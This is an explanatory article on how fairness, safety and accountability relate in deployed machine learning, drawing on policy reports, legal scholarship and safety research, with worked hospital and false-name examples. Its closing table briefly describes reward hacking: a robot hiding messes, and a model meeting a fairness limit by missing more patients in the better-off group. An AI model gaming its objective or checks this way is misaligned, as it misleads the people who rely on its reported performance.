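# How fairness, safety and accountability are related in deployed machine learning systems

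## The claim that fairness and safety are related problems

A machine learning system is a computer program that derives its rules from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. Banks, courts and hospitals use machine learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, who waits in jail for trial or which patient a doctor sees first, and carmakers use them to steer vehicles. Much of the debate about these systems concerns fairness, safety and accountability. Fairness means treating people and groups without unjustified disadvantage. Safety means keeping both the expected harm and the possibility of unforeseen harm low. Accountability means that a person or organisation must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how the three are related.

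*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the White House in October 2016, was an early official statement that fairness and safety are related. The National Science and Technology Council produced it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The Council associates AI that makes consequential decisions about people with concerns about justice, fairness and accountability, which two White House reports on big data had already raised in 2014 and May 2016. It associates AI that controls physical equipment with concerns about safety. The Council then writes, "At a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related" (p. 30). Its reason is that in both areas practitioners want to stop deliberate discrimination or failure, avoid unintended consequences, and gather evidence that gives stakeholders justified confidence that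 unintended failures are unlikely.

The opening words limit the Council's claim, which is that fairness and safety involve similar work for the people who build these systems. The Council did not argue that the two have the same moral basis, or that one law could cover both.

### The three shared aims

Intentional discrimination corresponds to what US law calls disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, usually on purpose. The parallel in safety is deliberately making a system fail. The Council acknowledged that developers can build biased algorithms on purpose, but it wrote far more about unintended bias.

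One example comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some online services require real names and use a model to detect false ones. Suppose the model learns that a first name is more likely to be false if it occurs only once in the data. This rule works across the whole population, because people who invent names tend to choose fanciful ones. But a small ethnic group with its own first names will also have many that occur only once, so the service may close the accounts of people who gave their real names. This can happen because the group is small, even if the developers don't treat it differently and the data represent the population accurately.

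Lawyers would ask whether a gap between groups is disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Black employees at a generating plant sued their employer. The US Supreme Court held that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Employers could still use tests, but a test could control employment decisions only if it reasonably measured job performance. A predictive model is a test in this sense, so whether a gap between groups is lawful depends on its justification.

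Safety engineers have their own vocabulary for unintended consequences. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard. Whether people die also depends on the wind and the distance to the city, which the engineers do not control, so they concentrate on the hazard.

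*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines a harm as an unwanted outcome whose cost exceeds a threshold. Safety then involves both risk, which is the expected cost when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the probabilities are unknown because of missing knowledge that could in principle be obtained. A model trained on one city's patients may perform well there and still have a great deal of epistemic uncertainty in another city.

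The remaining aim is justified confidence, which means believing a claim about a system no more strongly than the evidence warrants. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives the usual engineering definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), requires an auditable written argument that sets out its evidence and assumptions. Engineers call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety.

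The Council's first aim covers intentional discrimination, but its third aim requires evidence only that *unintended* failures are unlikely. The shorter version of the passage in the executive summary omits intentional discrimination. Evidence that satisfies an honest developer's colleagues may do little to reassure people who suspect the developer of hiding something.

### What the Council recommended

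In the rest of the chapter, the Council was stricter about safety than about fairness. It said practitioners should not deploy a system unless they have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It set no such condition for fairness. It asked federal agencies that use AI for consequential decisions about individuals to take "extra care" over efficacy and fairness, through verification and validation (recommendation 16). In engineering, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether the system serves the need it was meant for. The Council also asked agencies that fund state and local governments to review their grant terms, so that AI products bought with the money come with evidence of efficacy and fairness and give sufficiently transparent results (recommendation 17).

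Recommendation 18 was that schools and universities teach ethics, security, privacy and safety as part of computing courses. Recommendation 19 was that AI professionals and safety professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering, with aircraft, bridges and power plants as models. Some respondents had asked for such a field, including Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who wanted the government to fund it. His comment is reproduced in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. MIRI called the Council's document "very promising", although the Council had concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. In 2016, "safety" could still refer both to the risks from a cleaning robot, as in the paper "Concrete Problems in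 AI Safety", which the Council quoted at length, and to the end of human control.

None of the four recommendations gives the people affected by a decision anywhere to take a complaint. The grant terms in recommendation 17 come closest to accountability, since a funder can refuse to pay.

### The photo-captioning case

The Council illustrated the need for evidence with a model that captioned photographs. The model was accurate on a high percentage of all photos in tests, but in use it captioned some close-up pictures of dark-skinned faces "gorilla". It had no concept of race and no information about the history that makes this insult so grave. The Council thought the developers could have prevented the error by testing more extensively, checking how the model labelled human faces in particular, and showing some results to people who could recognise an unacceptable one.

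The reason a good average can hide such an error lies in how developers usually train and score a model. They choose the rule with the lowest average loss over the examples they have:

average loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

Here m is the number of examples and each L measures how far one prediction is from the truth. Every example has the same weight, so errors confined to a rare kind of photo barely change the total. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the usual loss measures distance from the right answer and leaves out the harm a mistake does to a person. A simple count of errors gives the same weight to labeling a man as a gorilla and labeling a spaniel as a terrier.

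In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". According to Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), one of the company's fixes was to remove gorillas and some other primates from the list of labels. New York Times journalists, whose article is in the AI Incident Database, tested the app again eight years later, and PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the label had not come back. Google had removed the hazard, but removing a label does not by itself improve a model's ability to tell faces from apes, so the fix is poor evidence that the model had become better at recognising Black people.

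Whether this was a safety failure depends on the definition of safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh place informational products, such as media recommendation and spam filtering, mostly outside safety, because their errors seldom have an immediate and severe human cost. A photo app seems similar to these products. Leveson and Thomas, however, count as a loss anything that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, so Alciné's complaint is enough to make this a safety failure. The definitions disagree because they differ on who decides how serious a harm must be to count.

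### A hospital example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to flag patients for urgent review. In one month, the model assesses 10,000 patients in two groups, A and B. In each group, 4% of patients need urgent review. The model misses some of these patients.

| | Patients | Truly urgent | Missed | Share of urgent patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,500 | 380 | 38 | 10% |
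| Group B | 500 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 42 | 10.5% |

A manager who sees only the bottom row learns that the model misses about one urgent patient in ten, which is true for group A but badly wrong for group B. The overall miss rate also depends very little on the smaller group. If the model missed all 20 of B's urgent patients, that rate would rise only to 14.5%.

A safety analysis would start with the 42 urgent patients who were not flagged. Each missed flag is a hazard, but whether it leads to harm depends on things outside the model, such as whether a nurse notices. Most of the 42 are in group A. Cutting A's miss rate from 10% to 9% would prevent about four misses a month, roughly as many as eliminating every miss in group B. A hospital that wanted only to reduce the total number of misses could reasonably leave B for later.

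Someone concerned with fairness will start with the two miss rates, since an urgent patient in group B is twice as likely to be missed. Comparing groups is only one way to measure fairness. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on fairness, safety and accountability, contrasts group fairness, which looks for similar outcomes across groups, with individual fairness, usually understood as treating similar people alike, and warns that strictly enforcing one can violate the other. The rates also don't show why the gap exists. The model may have learned from too few patients like those in B, the illness may present differently in that group, or four misses among twenty patients may be due to chance.

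The law may not settle the matter either. If B is a racial minority and the hospital is in the United States, an unintended gap would be a question of disparate impact. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new federal rule under which the health department no longer uses disparate impact to find discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal funding.

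Those who might have to answer for the misses include the company that trained the model, the hospital that bought it and the doctor who relied on it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives a test for whether any of them is accountable. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament; the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor must face possible consequences. If the hospital only published the table above, it would be transparent but, by this test, not yet accountable, because no particular forum would have to examine the numbers.

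### Four views of the relation

Ten years after the Council wrote, fairness and safety have largely separate literatures. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from about 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. This is partly because the sorting put each paper in a single class and assigned discrimination to "ethics" from the start. The sorting does not as easily explain why only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro also note that most leading developers' safety frameworks contain no trigger for discrimination, though those of NVIDIA and Cohere do cover it.

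There are four competing views of how fairness, safety and accountability should be related. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that AI safety covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including research on bias. Others object that people are owed fair treatment as a matter of justice, even when unfair treatment does them no measurable harm. A third group would reserve the word "safety" for preventing catastrophe, a usage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini find among safety researchers and reject. A fourth group puts accountability first, arguing that definitions of fairness and safety protect nobody until someone has to answer for meeting them.

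The hospital would get different advice from each because they differ on four questions. Would a safer model, with fewer misses overall, also be fairer to group B? Can the hospital support a claim of fairness with the methods engineers use to argue that an aircraft is safe? How many patients must it test before a gap like the one between 10% and 20% justifies a conclusion? And what evidence would be enough if the company that sold the model had known about the gap and kept quiet?

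## What the debates over big data and algorithmic accountability had established

Two White House officials wrote in the opening letter of the National Science and Technology Council's report that it built on three earlier reports about big data, the analysis of very large collections of records. Those reports covered decisions about credit, jobs and policing. By then, people had been asking who should answer for a computer's mistakes for about twenty years.

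### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as organisations handed important tasks to computers, fewer people would answer for the results. She adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty actions caused it, and described four barriers to assigning blame in this way. "Accountability in an Algorithmic Society" (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

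Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "many hands". Companies write software in teams, use modules from other companies and run the result on someone else's hardware, so it is hard to find out whose action caused a failure. Another is the habit of calling errors "bugs". If programmers regard errors as inevitable, nobody is considered at fault, and the public ends up with "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". People also blame the computer itself, often sincerely, because it now does a job that a responsible person used to do. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products, while their licences disclaimed responsibility for damage.

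The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the standard example. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. The manufacturer had relied on software for safety checks that earlier models performed in hardware. After the accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case, applies Nissenbaum's barriers to the accidents.

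Nissenbaum proposed an explicit standard of care for software developers and strict liability for the harm their products cause, under which the producer pays even if nobody proves fault. *Opening the sources of accountability*, an article in the journal First Monday, supports the standard of care but rejects strict liability as unjust. It separates ordinary programming errors, which a careful reader of the code can usually find, from failures in conditions that the designers never foresaw. For example, an American missile warning system once mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack because its designers had not allowed for them. The article argues that these engineers do not deserve the same treatment as careless programmers. Cooper and colleagues defend strict liability on the grounds that someone has to bear the cost of bad luck, and it should be whoever is best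 placed to prevent the harm. Their argument seems stronger for machine learning, where many failures come from unforeseen conditions and victims would otherwise pay for most of them.

### Automated decisions in government

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), found similar problems in American public administration. US agencies normally invite public comment before making general rules, and individuals are entitled to notice and a hearing when those rules are applied to them. Citron argued that automated systems make rules as well as apply them, because programmers change rules when they translate them into code, and that they do both without these safeguards.

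Her main case was Colorado's system for public benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule applied income limits that no law authorised, and so denied women with breast or cervical cancer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state took about two years to correct that rule, even though a newspaper had reported it. An audit found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases. Colorado had tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide.

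Caseworkers were supposed to review the computer's decisions. Citron attributed their failure to stop the errors partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. But some caseworkers knew the answers were wrong and entered fictitious data to get the right ones. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

A hearing was often little help either, because the system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so a claimant could not show where it had gone wrong. An expert might have found the error, but US courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its likely benefit. Citron pointed out that in one person's case the cost of examining the software looks enormous, while most of the benefit goes to thousands of other people with the same problem.

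Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails and publish their source code, and she wanted hearing officers to explain in writing why they relied on a computer's decision. She also wanted independent policy experts to write test cases with known correct answers, which agencies would run before launch and after every policy change. In Texas, a 2007 audit of a similar system found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. Citron suggested in a footnote that agencies might keep the tests secret, since a vendor who knew them could add hidden code to pass them.

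Ryan Calo and Citron concluded in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that programmers had put wrong rules into benefits systems more often through mistakes or inattention than through malice. The comparison with public administration had also come up at the Council's 2016 workshops. One speaker noted that legislatures delegate power to agencies for their expertise but limit it through due process and oversight. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for delegating decisions to machines.

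### From collecting data to using it

In 2014 most policy on personal data was about privacy, and it relied on notice and consent, in which a company said what it would collect and the customer agreed. That January President Obama asked his adviser John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of big data. Podesta's team reported in May and warned that big data could undermine civil rights protections in housing, credit, employment, health and education. It recommended that civil rights and consumer protection agencies gain the technical expertise to detect discriminatory outcomes.

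The mathematician Jeremy Kun gives an example of the problem in *What does it mean for an algorithm to be fair* (2015). A bank advertises high-interest loans and uses an algorithm to show each visitor the advertisement they are most likely to click on. If poor people with little education have clicked on these advertisements more often in the past, the algorithm will keep showing them the expensive loans. In the United States, many of these people belong to racial minorities. This can happen even if the bank collected all its data with permission.

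The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside scientists and engineers, published its own study in the same month. The advisers thought notice and consent no longer worked, because hardly anyone reads the notices and because harmless-looking data can become revealing when combined. They recommended that policy focus more on how organisations use data and less on how they collect and analyse it. This emphasis made fairness more central, because a model can disadvantage people by applying patterns learned from others, even if it holds little data about them.

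The White House's May 2016 report focused on civil rights from the start. It covered credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice, and divided the causes of discrimination into problems with the data and problems with the design of the algorithm. It also described possible benefits, such as a lender approving people with no credit history by looking at their rent or phone payments. It called for "equal opportunity by design" and for research on auditing and outside testing. All three documents were policy reviews built on examples and existing research, so they provide good evidence that discrimination can happen without intent, but little evidence of how often it does.

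### How a model comes to discriminate

*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, gave the most detailed account of the causes of discrimination, describing several points at which it can enter a model. They posted a draft in August 2014 and published the final article in 2016.

A model needs something measurable to predict, and "a good employee" is not measurable. An employer might instead predict how long people will stay in the job, but this would count against any group that tends to leave early, even if its members do excellent work. A hospital looking for its sickest patients might predict their future costs because it already has the bills. Cost would then be a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of what matters. Patients who receive less treatment for the same illness would seem healthier than they are.

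A model learns from examples that someone has labelled, and the labels may record prejudice. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program designed to reproduce its staff's earlier decisions. The staff had tended to reject women and ethnic minorities, so the program did too. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) notes that such a model would seem to perform well in standard evaluations, because evaluators usually compare its answers with more decisions of the same kind. Correcting the labels is hard, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

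A data sample can contain too little about some groups. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' phones to find potholes. Poor and elderly people were less likely to own smartphones, so the city risked sending its repair crews mainly to richer and younger neighbourhoods. It dealt with this by giving the app first to road inspectors, who drove everywhere. A sample can also contain too much about a group. If managers watch some workers more closely than others, they will record more of those workers' mistakes.

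Features are the facts about each person that a model uses, and they may be too crude to distinguish between members of a group. An employer who relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will overlook good candidates from less famous universities, including many Black and Hispanic graduates in the United States. More informative features cost money to collect, so an employer can save money by continuing to misjudge people.

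Even accurate and relevant features can act as proxies for race or sex. A postcode may help predict whether someone will repay a loan and also reveal a good deal about their race. Deleting the race column does not solve this, because a model can reconstruct much of that information from the remaining features. If every feature correlated with race is removed, too little information may be left for useful predictions.

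In **masking**, a prejudiced employer does any of these things on purpose, such as choosing a biased sample, and then points to a neutral-looking model. An outsider who sees only the model may be unable to tell whether the bias was deliberate or careless.

Only masking requires bad intent, so the rest of the list supports the Council's emphasis on unintended consequences. Unfairness from proxies is the hardest kind to remove through better engineering. The model may be making no technical mistake, because past inequality has made race informative about income or health. More testing can't settle whether to act on an accurate prediction of this kind, because that is a question about justice.

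US law did not offer a clear answer either. A model that excludes more Black applicants may still meet the job-performance standard from *Griggs* because it is accurate. A post on the draft in the data science blog mathbabe (2014) gave the short answer that existing law was not equipped for unintentional discrimination by such models. Barocas and Selbst (2015) testified about big data in hiring before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

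### Hardt's example in numbers

Hardt's example of a false-name detector illustrates another cause of unfairness, the small size of a group. He published it in September 2014 in *How big data is unfair*, an essay disputing the common belief that algorithms tend to be fair because mathematics is neutral. That year he and Barocas organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at a leading machine learning conference.

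Some invented numbers show how the effect arises. A service has 100,000 accounts, of which 2,000 have false names. Of the people using their real names, 97,000 belong to a majority and 1,000 to a minority. Each group uses 500 first names, all equally common, and the groups have no names in common. If n is the number of people in a group, the chance that a given member is the only one with their first name is:

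chance of a unique name = (499/500)ⁿ⁻¹

A member of the minority has about a 13.5% chance of having a name that occurs only once, so about 135 of its 1,000 members do. For the majority the chance is practically zero. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 false names also occur only once. A model that flags every unique name will catch those 1,200, miss the other 800 and wrongly flag about 135 real people. It makes about 935 errors, whereas a model that flagged nobody would make 2,000, so a developer who wants the fewest errors will choose this rule. It is right about 99% of accounts, and everyone it wrongly flags belongs to the minority.

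If the minority had 5,000 members and the same 500 names, the rule would flag fewer than one of them on average. The problem therefore comes entirely from the group's size, and removing prejudice from the labels would not reduce it. More data on the minority would help, as would a human check before the service closes an account. Hardt also pointed out that models usually become more accurate with more examples, so they can be less accurate for small groups even without a rule like this one.

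### Testing from the outside

Citron called for source code to be published, assuming that a reader could learn from it what a system would do. By 2014 several researchers doubted that publishing code was enough, because the code that trains a model may be short and ordinary, while the model's behaviour depends on the data. Companies also refused to publish their code, and some argued that openness would help spammers and cheats.

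In *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about search engines, credit scores and finance, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that companies were learning more and more about people while trade secrecy kept people from learning how companies judged them. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Pasquale proposed that regulators be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on their scores.

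Some journalists investigated algorithms without waiting for regulators. In 2014 Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, published a guide to what he called algorithmic accountability reporting, in which journalists vary a system's inputs and record its outputs. One of his examples was a 2012 investigation by Wall Street Journal reporters, who found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, showed customers different prices, apparently depending on how close they were to a competitor's shop. Areas with lower prices tended to have higher incomes, although nothing suggested that Staples intended to charge poorer people more.

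"Auditing Algorithms" (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, takes its model from housing research, in which a Black tester and a white tester with similar finances apply for the same flat. The paper compares five ways to audit a site's algorithms. Researchers can read the code, ask users about their experience, send the site many automated queries, create fake accounts, or recruit real users to run the tests. Sandvig and colleagues considered recruiting real users the most promising, partly because automated queries and fake accounts may break a site's terms of service and expose researchers to prosecution under US computer crime law.

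In a 2013 study, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney tested online advertising from the outside by searching for more than 2,000 names on two websites and recording the advertisements that appeared. On one of the sites, names typical of Black Americans were 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting that the person had an arrest record. She could not tell whether the advertiser, Google's software or the clicks of earlier users had caused the difference. Outside tests often cannot identify the cause of a gap they find. Journalists at ProPublica also worked from the outside in May 2016, when they examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

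The Council's chapter reflects this change of emphasis. It describes testing a system "in the wild", by observing how it responds to real situations, and black-box testing, in which the tester makes up the inputs. With made-up inputs, the tester can change one attribute of a person and keep the rest the same, which is difficult with real people. The Council also listed publishing a system's design as an option, and accepted that companies might keep some information private. Meanwhile, Joshua Kroll and colleagues were working on cryptographic proofs that a decision had followed a fixed rule, even if the rule stayed secret.

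### What machine learning changed

All four of Nissenbaum's barriers remained. "Many hands" became a bigger problem, because developers now often start from a model that another company trained for general use. If the model fails in a hospital, the company that trained it can say the hospital used it for the wrong purpose, and the hospital can say nobody explained its limits.

The bigger change was that developers could no longer say exactly what their systems should do in each case. Lawyers could compare Colorado's 900 incorrect rules with the statutes and show that each was wrong. There is no such text to check a learned model against, and people often use machine learning because nobody can write the rule down. At the Council's workshops, experts warned that the behaviour of advanced systems was inherently difficult to predict or explain. Cooper and colleagues note that changing just the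 order of the training examples can produce a model that behaves differently.

Model error gives developers a better excuse than "bugs", because every useful model makes some errors and a developer can present the error rate as a property of the technology. Suppose the contract for the hospital's patient-flagging model allowed it to miss up to 12% of urgent patients. The model misses 10.5%, so the company could say that all 42 missed patients were within the agreed limit, including the four in group B, where the rate is 20%. Cooper and colleagues argue that people chose the limit and can answer for it. They also point out that researchers could have dismissed unfairness as an unavoidable result of biased data, but many looked for ways to correct it and came to expect the same of developers.

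Physical harm was new to the big data debate, though the Therac-25 shows that it was not new to computing. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit can appeal and may get the money back, but someone hit by a self-driving car may not recover. The Council was particularly worried about moving systems from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world", where they would meet things their designers had not anticipated. The missile warning system had failed in this way. The Council distinguished decisions about people from control of equipment, but an unfair decision about a person can also be physically dangerous. Colorado's computer controlled no machinery, yet its rule on breast and cervical cancer could have left a woman without treatment.

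## The view that unfairness is one kind of harm and fairness belongs to safety

Some researchers argue that fairness is part of safety and needs no framework of its own, because unfair treatment by a machine is a harm and safety means preventing harm. A woman who lost her cancer treatment because of Colorado's rule, for example, would hardly care whether officials called that unfair or unsafe. Varshney and Alemzadeh developed this view for engineers, and the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defended a broader version of it.

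### Why a low average error is not enough

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. The definition comes from general engineering, and Varshney had already applied it to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016).

Developers normally train models to minimize average loss, which reduces risk but does little about epistemic uncertainty, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. The training examples may come from a different population than the people the model will be used on. Even if they come from the right population, they may include almost no one from a rare group. The model's predictions for that group then depend almost entirely on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into that type of model, rather than on evidence. The theory connecting average loss in training with average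 loss in use also relies on large numbers of cases, so a clinic that uses a model on a handful of patients may see far worse results than the average suggests.

All these problems tend to be worse for small groups, which is the best reason for treating fairness as part of safety. A fairness check that compares miss rates can find a gap only after the model has missed people. Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition, a hospital already has a safety problem if its training data contain few patients like those in group B, even if it has not recorded a miss.

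They also point out that an error's severity depends on whose interests are considered. Someone applying for a loan wants approval, and the lender wants to approve only people who will repay. Society wants the lender not to discriminate by religion or gender. The usual loss function reflects the lender's interests, so a developer who cares about the applicant's and society's interests has to add them deliberately.

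Varshney sorted applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where mistakes can change a person's life. Type B includes choosing which news story to show first and how much to compress a video. Type A systems also tend to have more epistemic uncertainty, because they make fewer predictions and often learn from unrepresentative data. Most of the decisions that worried the White House in its big data reports are Type A, so they count as safety problems under this definition of safety without a separate argument about fairness.

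### Four strategies and their uses for fairness

Engineers in older fields have four general strategies for making things safe, and Varshney and Alemzadeh adapted each to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. In machine learning, this means choosing models that people can interpret and leaving out features that do not cause the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh studied loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Including surnames made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. A lender could leave them out, although other features may carry some of the same information.

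**Safety reserves** are spare capacity, such as a bridge's ability to carry much more than its expected load. The fairness version is a limit on how much more harm a protected group may suffer than everyone else.

**Safe fail** means that a system does no damage when it stops working, like an electrical fuse. A model can fail safely by giving no answer and passing the case to a person. Developers usually have a model do this when a case is close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that where there are few examples, the position of the boundary is mostly guesswork, so a case can be far from it and still get the wrong answer. They would send every case with a rare combination of features to a person. An IBM model that predicted resignations was used on such cases, including an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else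 in the data.

The hospital could use the same rule for unusual patients in group B if it had staff to look at them quickly. Otherwise, the rule might make group B wait longer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a ranking system that makes no comparison between two items when its uncertainty is too high. It reports a check that the skipped comparisons were spread evenly across classes, so skipping them did not create a new bias.

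**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the model, such as audits, staff training and warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend publishing data as well as code. An outsider with the hospital model's training data could count how many patients in it were like those in group B.

### The limit of five to four

Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote the reserve for fairness as a formula:

harm to the protected group / harm to the other group ≤ 5/4

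The limit is based on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a hiring practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. That rule compares a benefit, being selected, whereas the limit compares harms, so the fraction is inverted to give a maximum ratio of 5/4. Varshney's earlier paper had set 4/5 as the minimum ratio of harms. Read literally, that would require the protected group to suffer at least 80% as much harm as everyone else, with no upper limit.

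To apply the formula to the hospital, suppose that group B is the protected group and that each missed urgent patient counts as one unit of harm. The model missed 4 of the 500 patients in group B and 38 of the 9,500 in group A. In the formula as printed, each half is an integral of the loss over one group's part of the whole population, and nothing divides it by the size of the group:

(4/10,000) / (38/10,000) = 4/38 ≈ 0.11

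The model passes easily. In fact it could never fail, because group B has only 20 urgent patients, and missing all of them would give a ratio of 20/38, or about 0.53. The harm per patient gives a different answer:

(4/500) / (38/9,500) = 0.8% / 0.4% = 2

The model now fails. To pass, it could miss at most two urgent patients in group B. Varshney and Alemzadeh say they want outcomes for protected groups to be not much more harmful than for others, which suggests they meant harm per person and left out the division by mistake. Other researchers have weighted by group size on purpose. Ferrara discusses a fairness measure that multiplies the gap between a group and everyone else by the group's share of the population, and cites the objection that this measure may fail to protect small groups even when they are treated very unfairly.

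The hospital would also get a different answer if it compared benefits instead of harms. The model catches 80% of urgent patients in group B and 90% in group A, a ratio of 0.89, which satisfies a four-fifths rule. But it misses 20% of urgent patients in group B and 10% in group A, so the miss rate is twice as high in group B. The mathematics of safety can therefore express a fairness requirement, but someone still has to decide whether to compare harms or benefits, because the definition of safety does not specify which to use.

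### A definition for the whole field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini focus more on how people ought to use the phrase "AI safety" than on how they do use it. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They judge this definition by whether it explains why the accepted examples of safety research belong to one field, and by whether it helps to reduce harm. A definition can affect harm because the boundaries of a field influence who gets funding and which experts politicians consult.

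Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this definition of AI safety with two narrower ones. Under the catastrophic conception, AI safety is mainly about disasters that future systems might cause. They reply that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it has no special connection with disasters. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both. Under the engineering conception, AI safety consists of applying the methods of safety engineering. This definition would exclude philosophical work on whether capable AI agents would seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

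For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community organised around catastrophe would automatically give low priority to work on present harms. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the one that related its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the objection that a broader field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that research on them would still come first if it promised the greatest reduction in harm.

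Their first argument seems stronger than their second, which comes close to assuming its conclusion. They stipulate that the broad community ranks projects by how much harm each would prevent, so it follows that this community prevents the most harm. Real funders have to estimate that harm, and a narrow field might do better if its members were better at judging one another's work.

People who hold this view want companies to combine their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the current separation in 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. About 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller argue that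 the fields share problems, such as how people can oversee complex systems, which accountability and the supervision of advanced AI both require. However, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the separation may have more to do with who works together than with what they study.

Some of the best evidence for combining the teams is that safety measures can themselves cause harm. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters for toxic language and hate speech, and some alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present these findings as ethics. A safety team that never read them could make a model worse for these users while believing it had made the model safer.

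### Fairness and the "concrete problems"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set much of the early technical agenda for the field. It describes five problems that can lead to accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The paper lists fairness separately, among related problems, many of which it says overlap with accidents. Still, for each of the five problems, there is a fairness failure that resembles it.

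| Problem | The cleaning robot | A similar fairness failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase that is in its way | An advertising system that maximises clicks steers poor people towards expensive loans |
| Reward hacking | It covers up messes so that it cannot see them | A model satisfies a limit on the gap between groups by missing more patients in the better-off group |
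| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask about every object before throwing it away | A hospital cannot afford to have doctors check every patient the model did not flag |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A company tests an unfinished product on people who never agreed to take part |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | A speech recogniser that learned from one accent mishears another |

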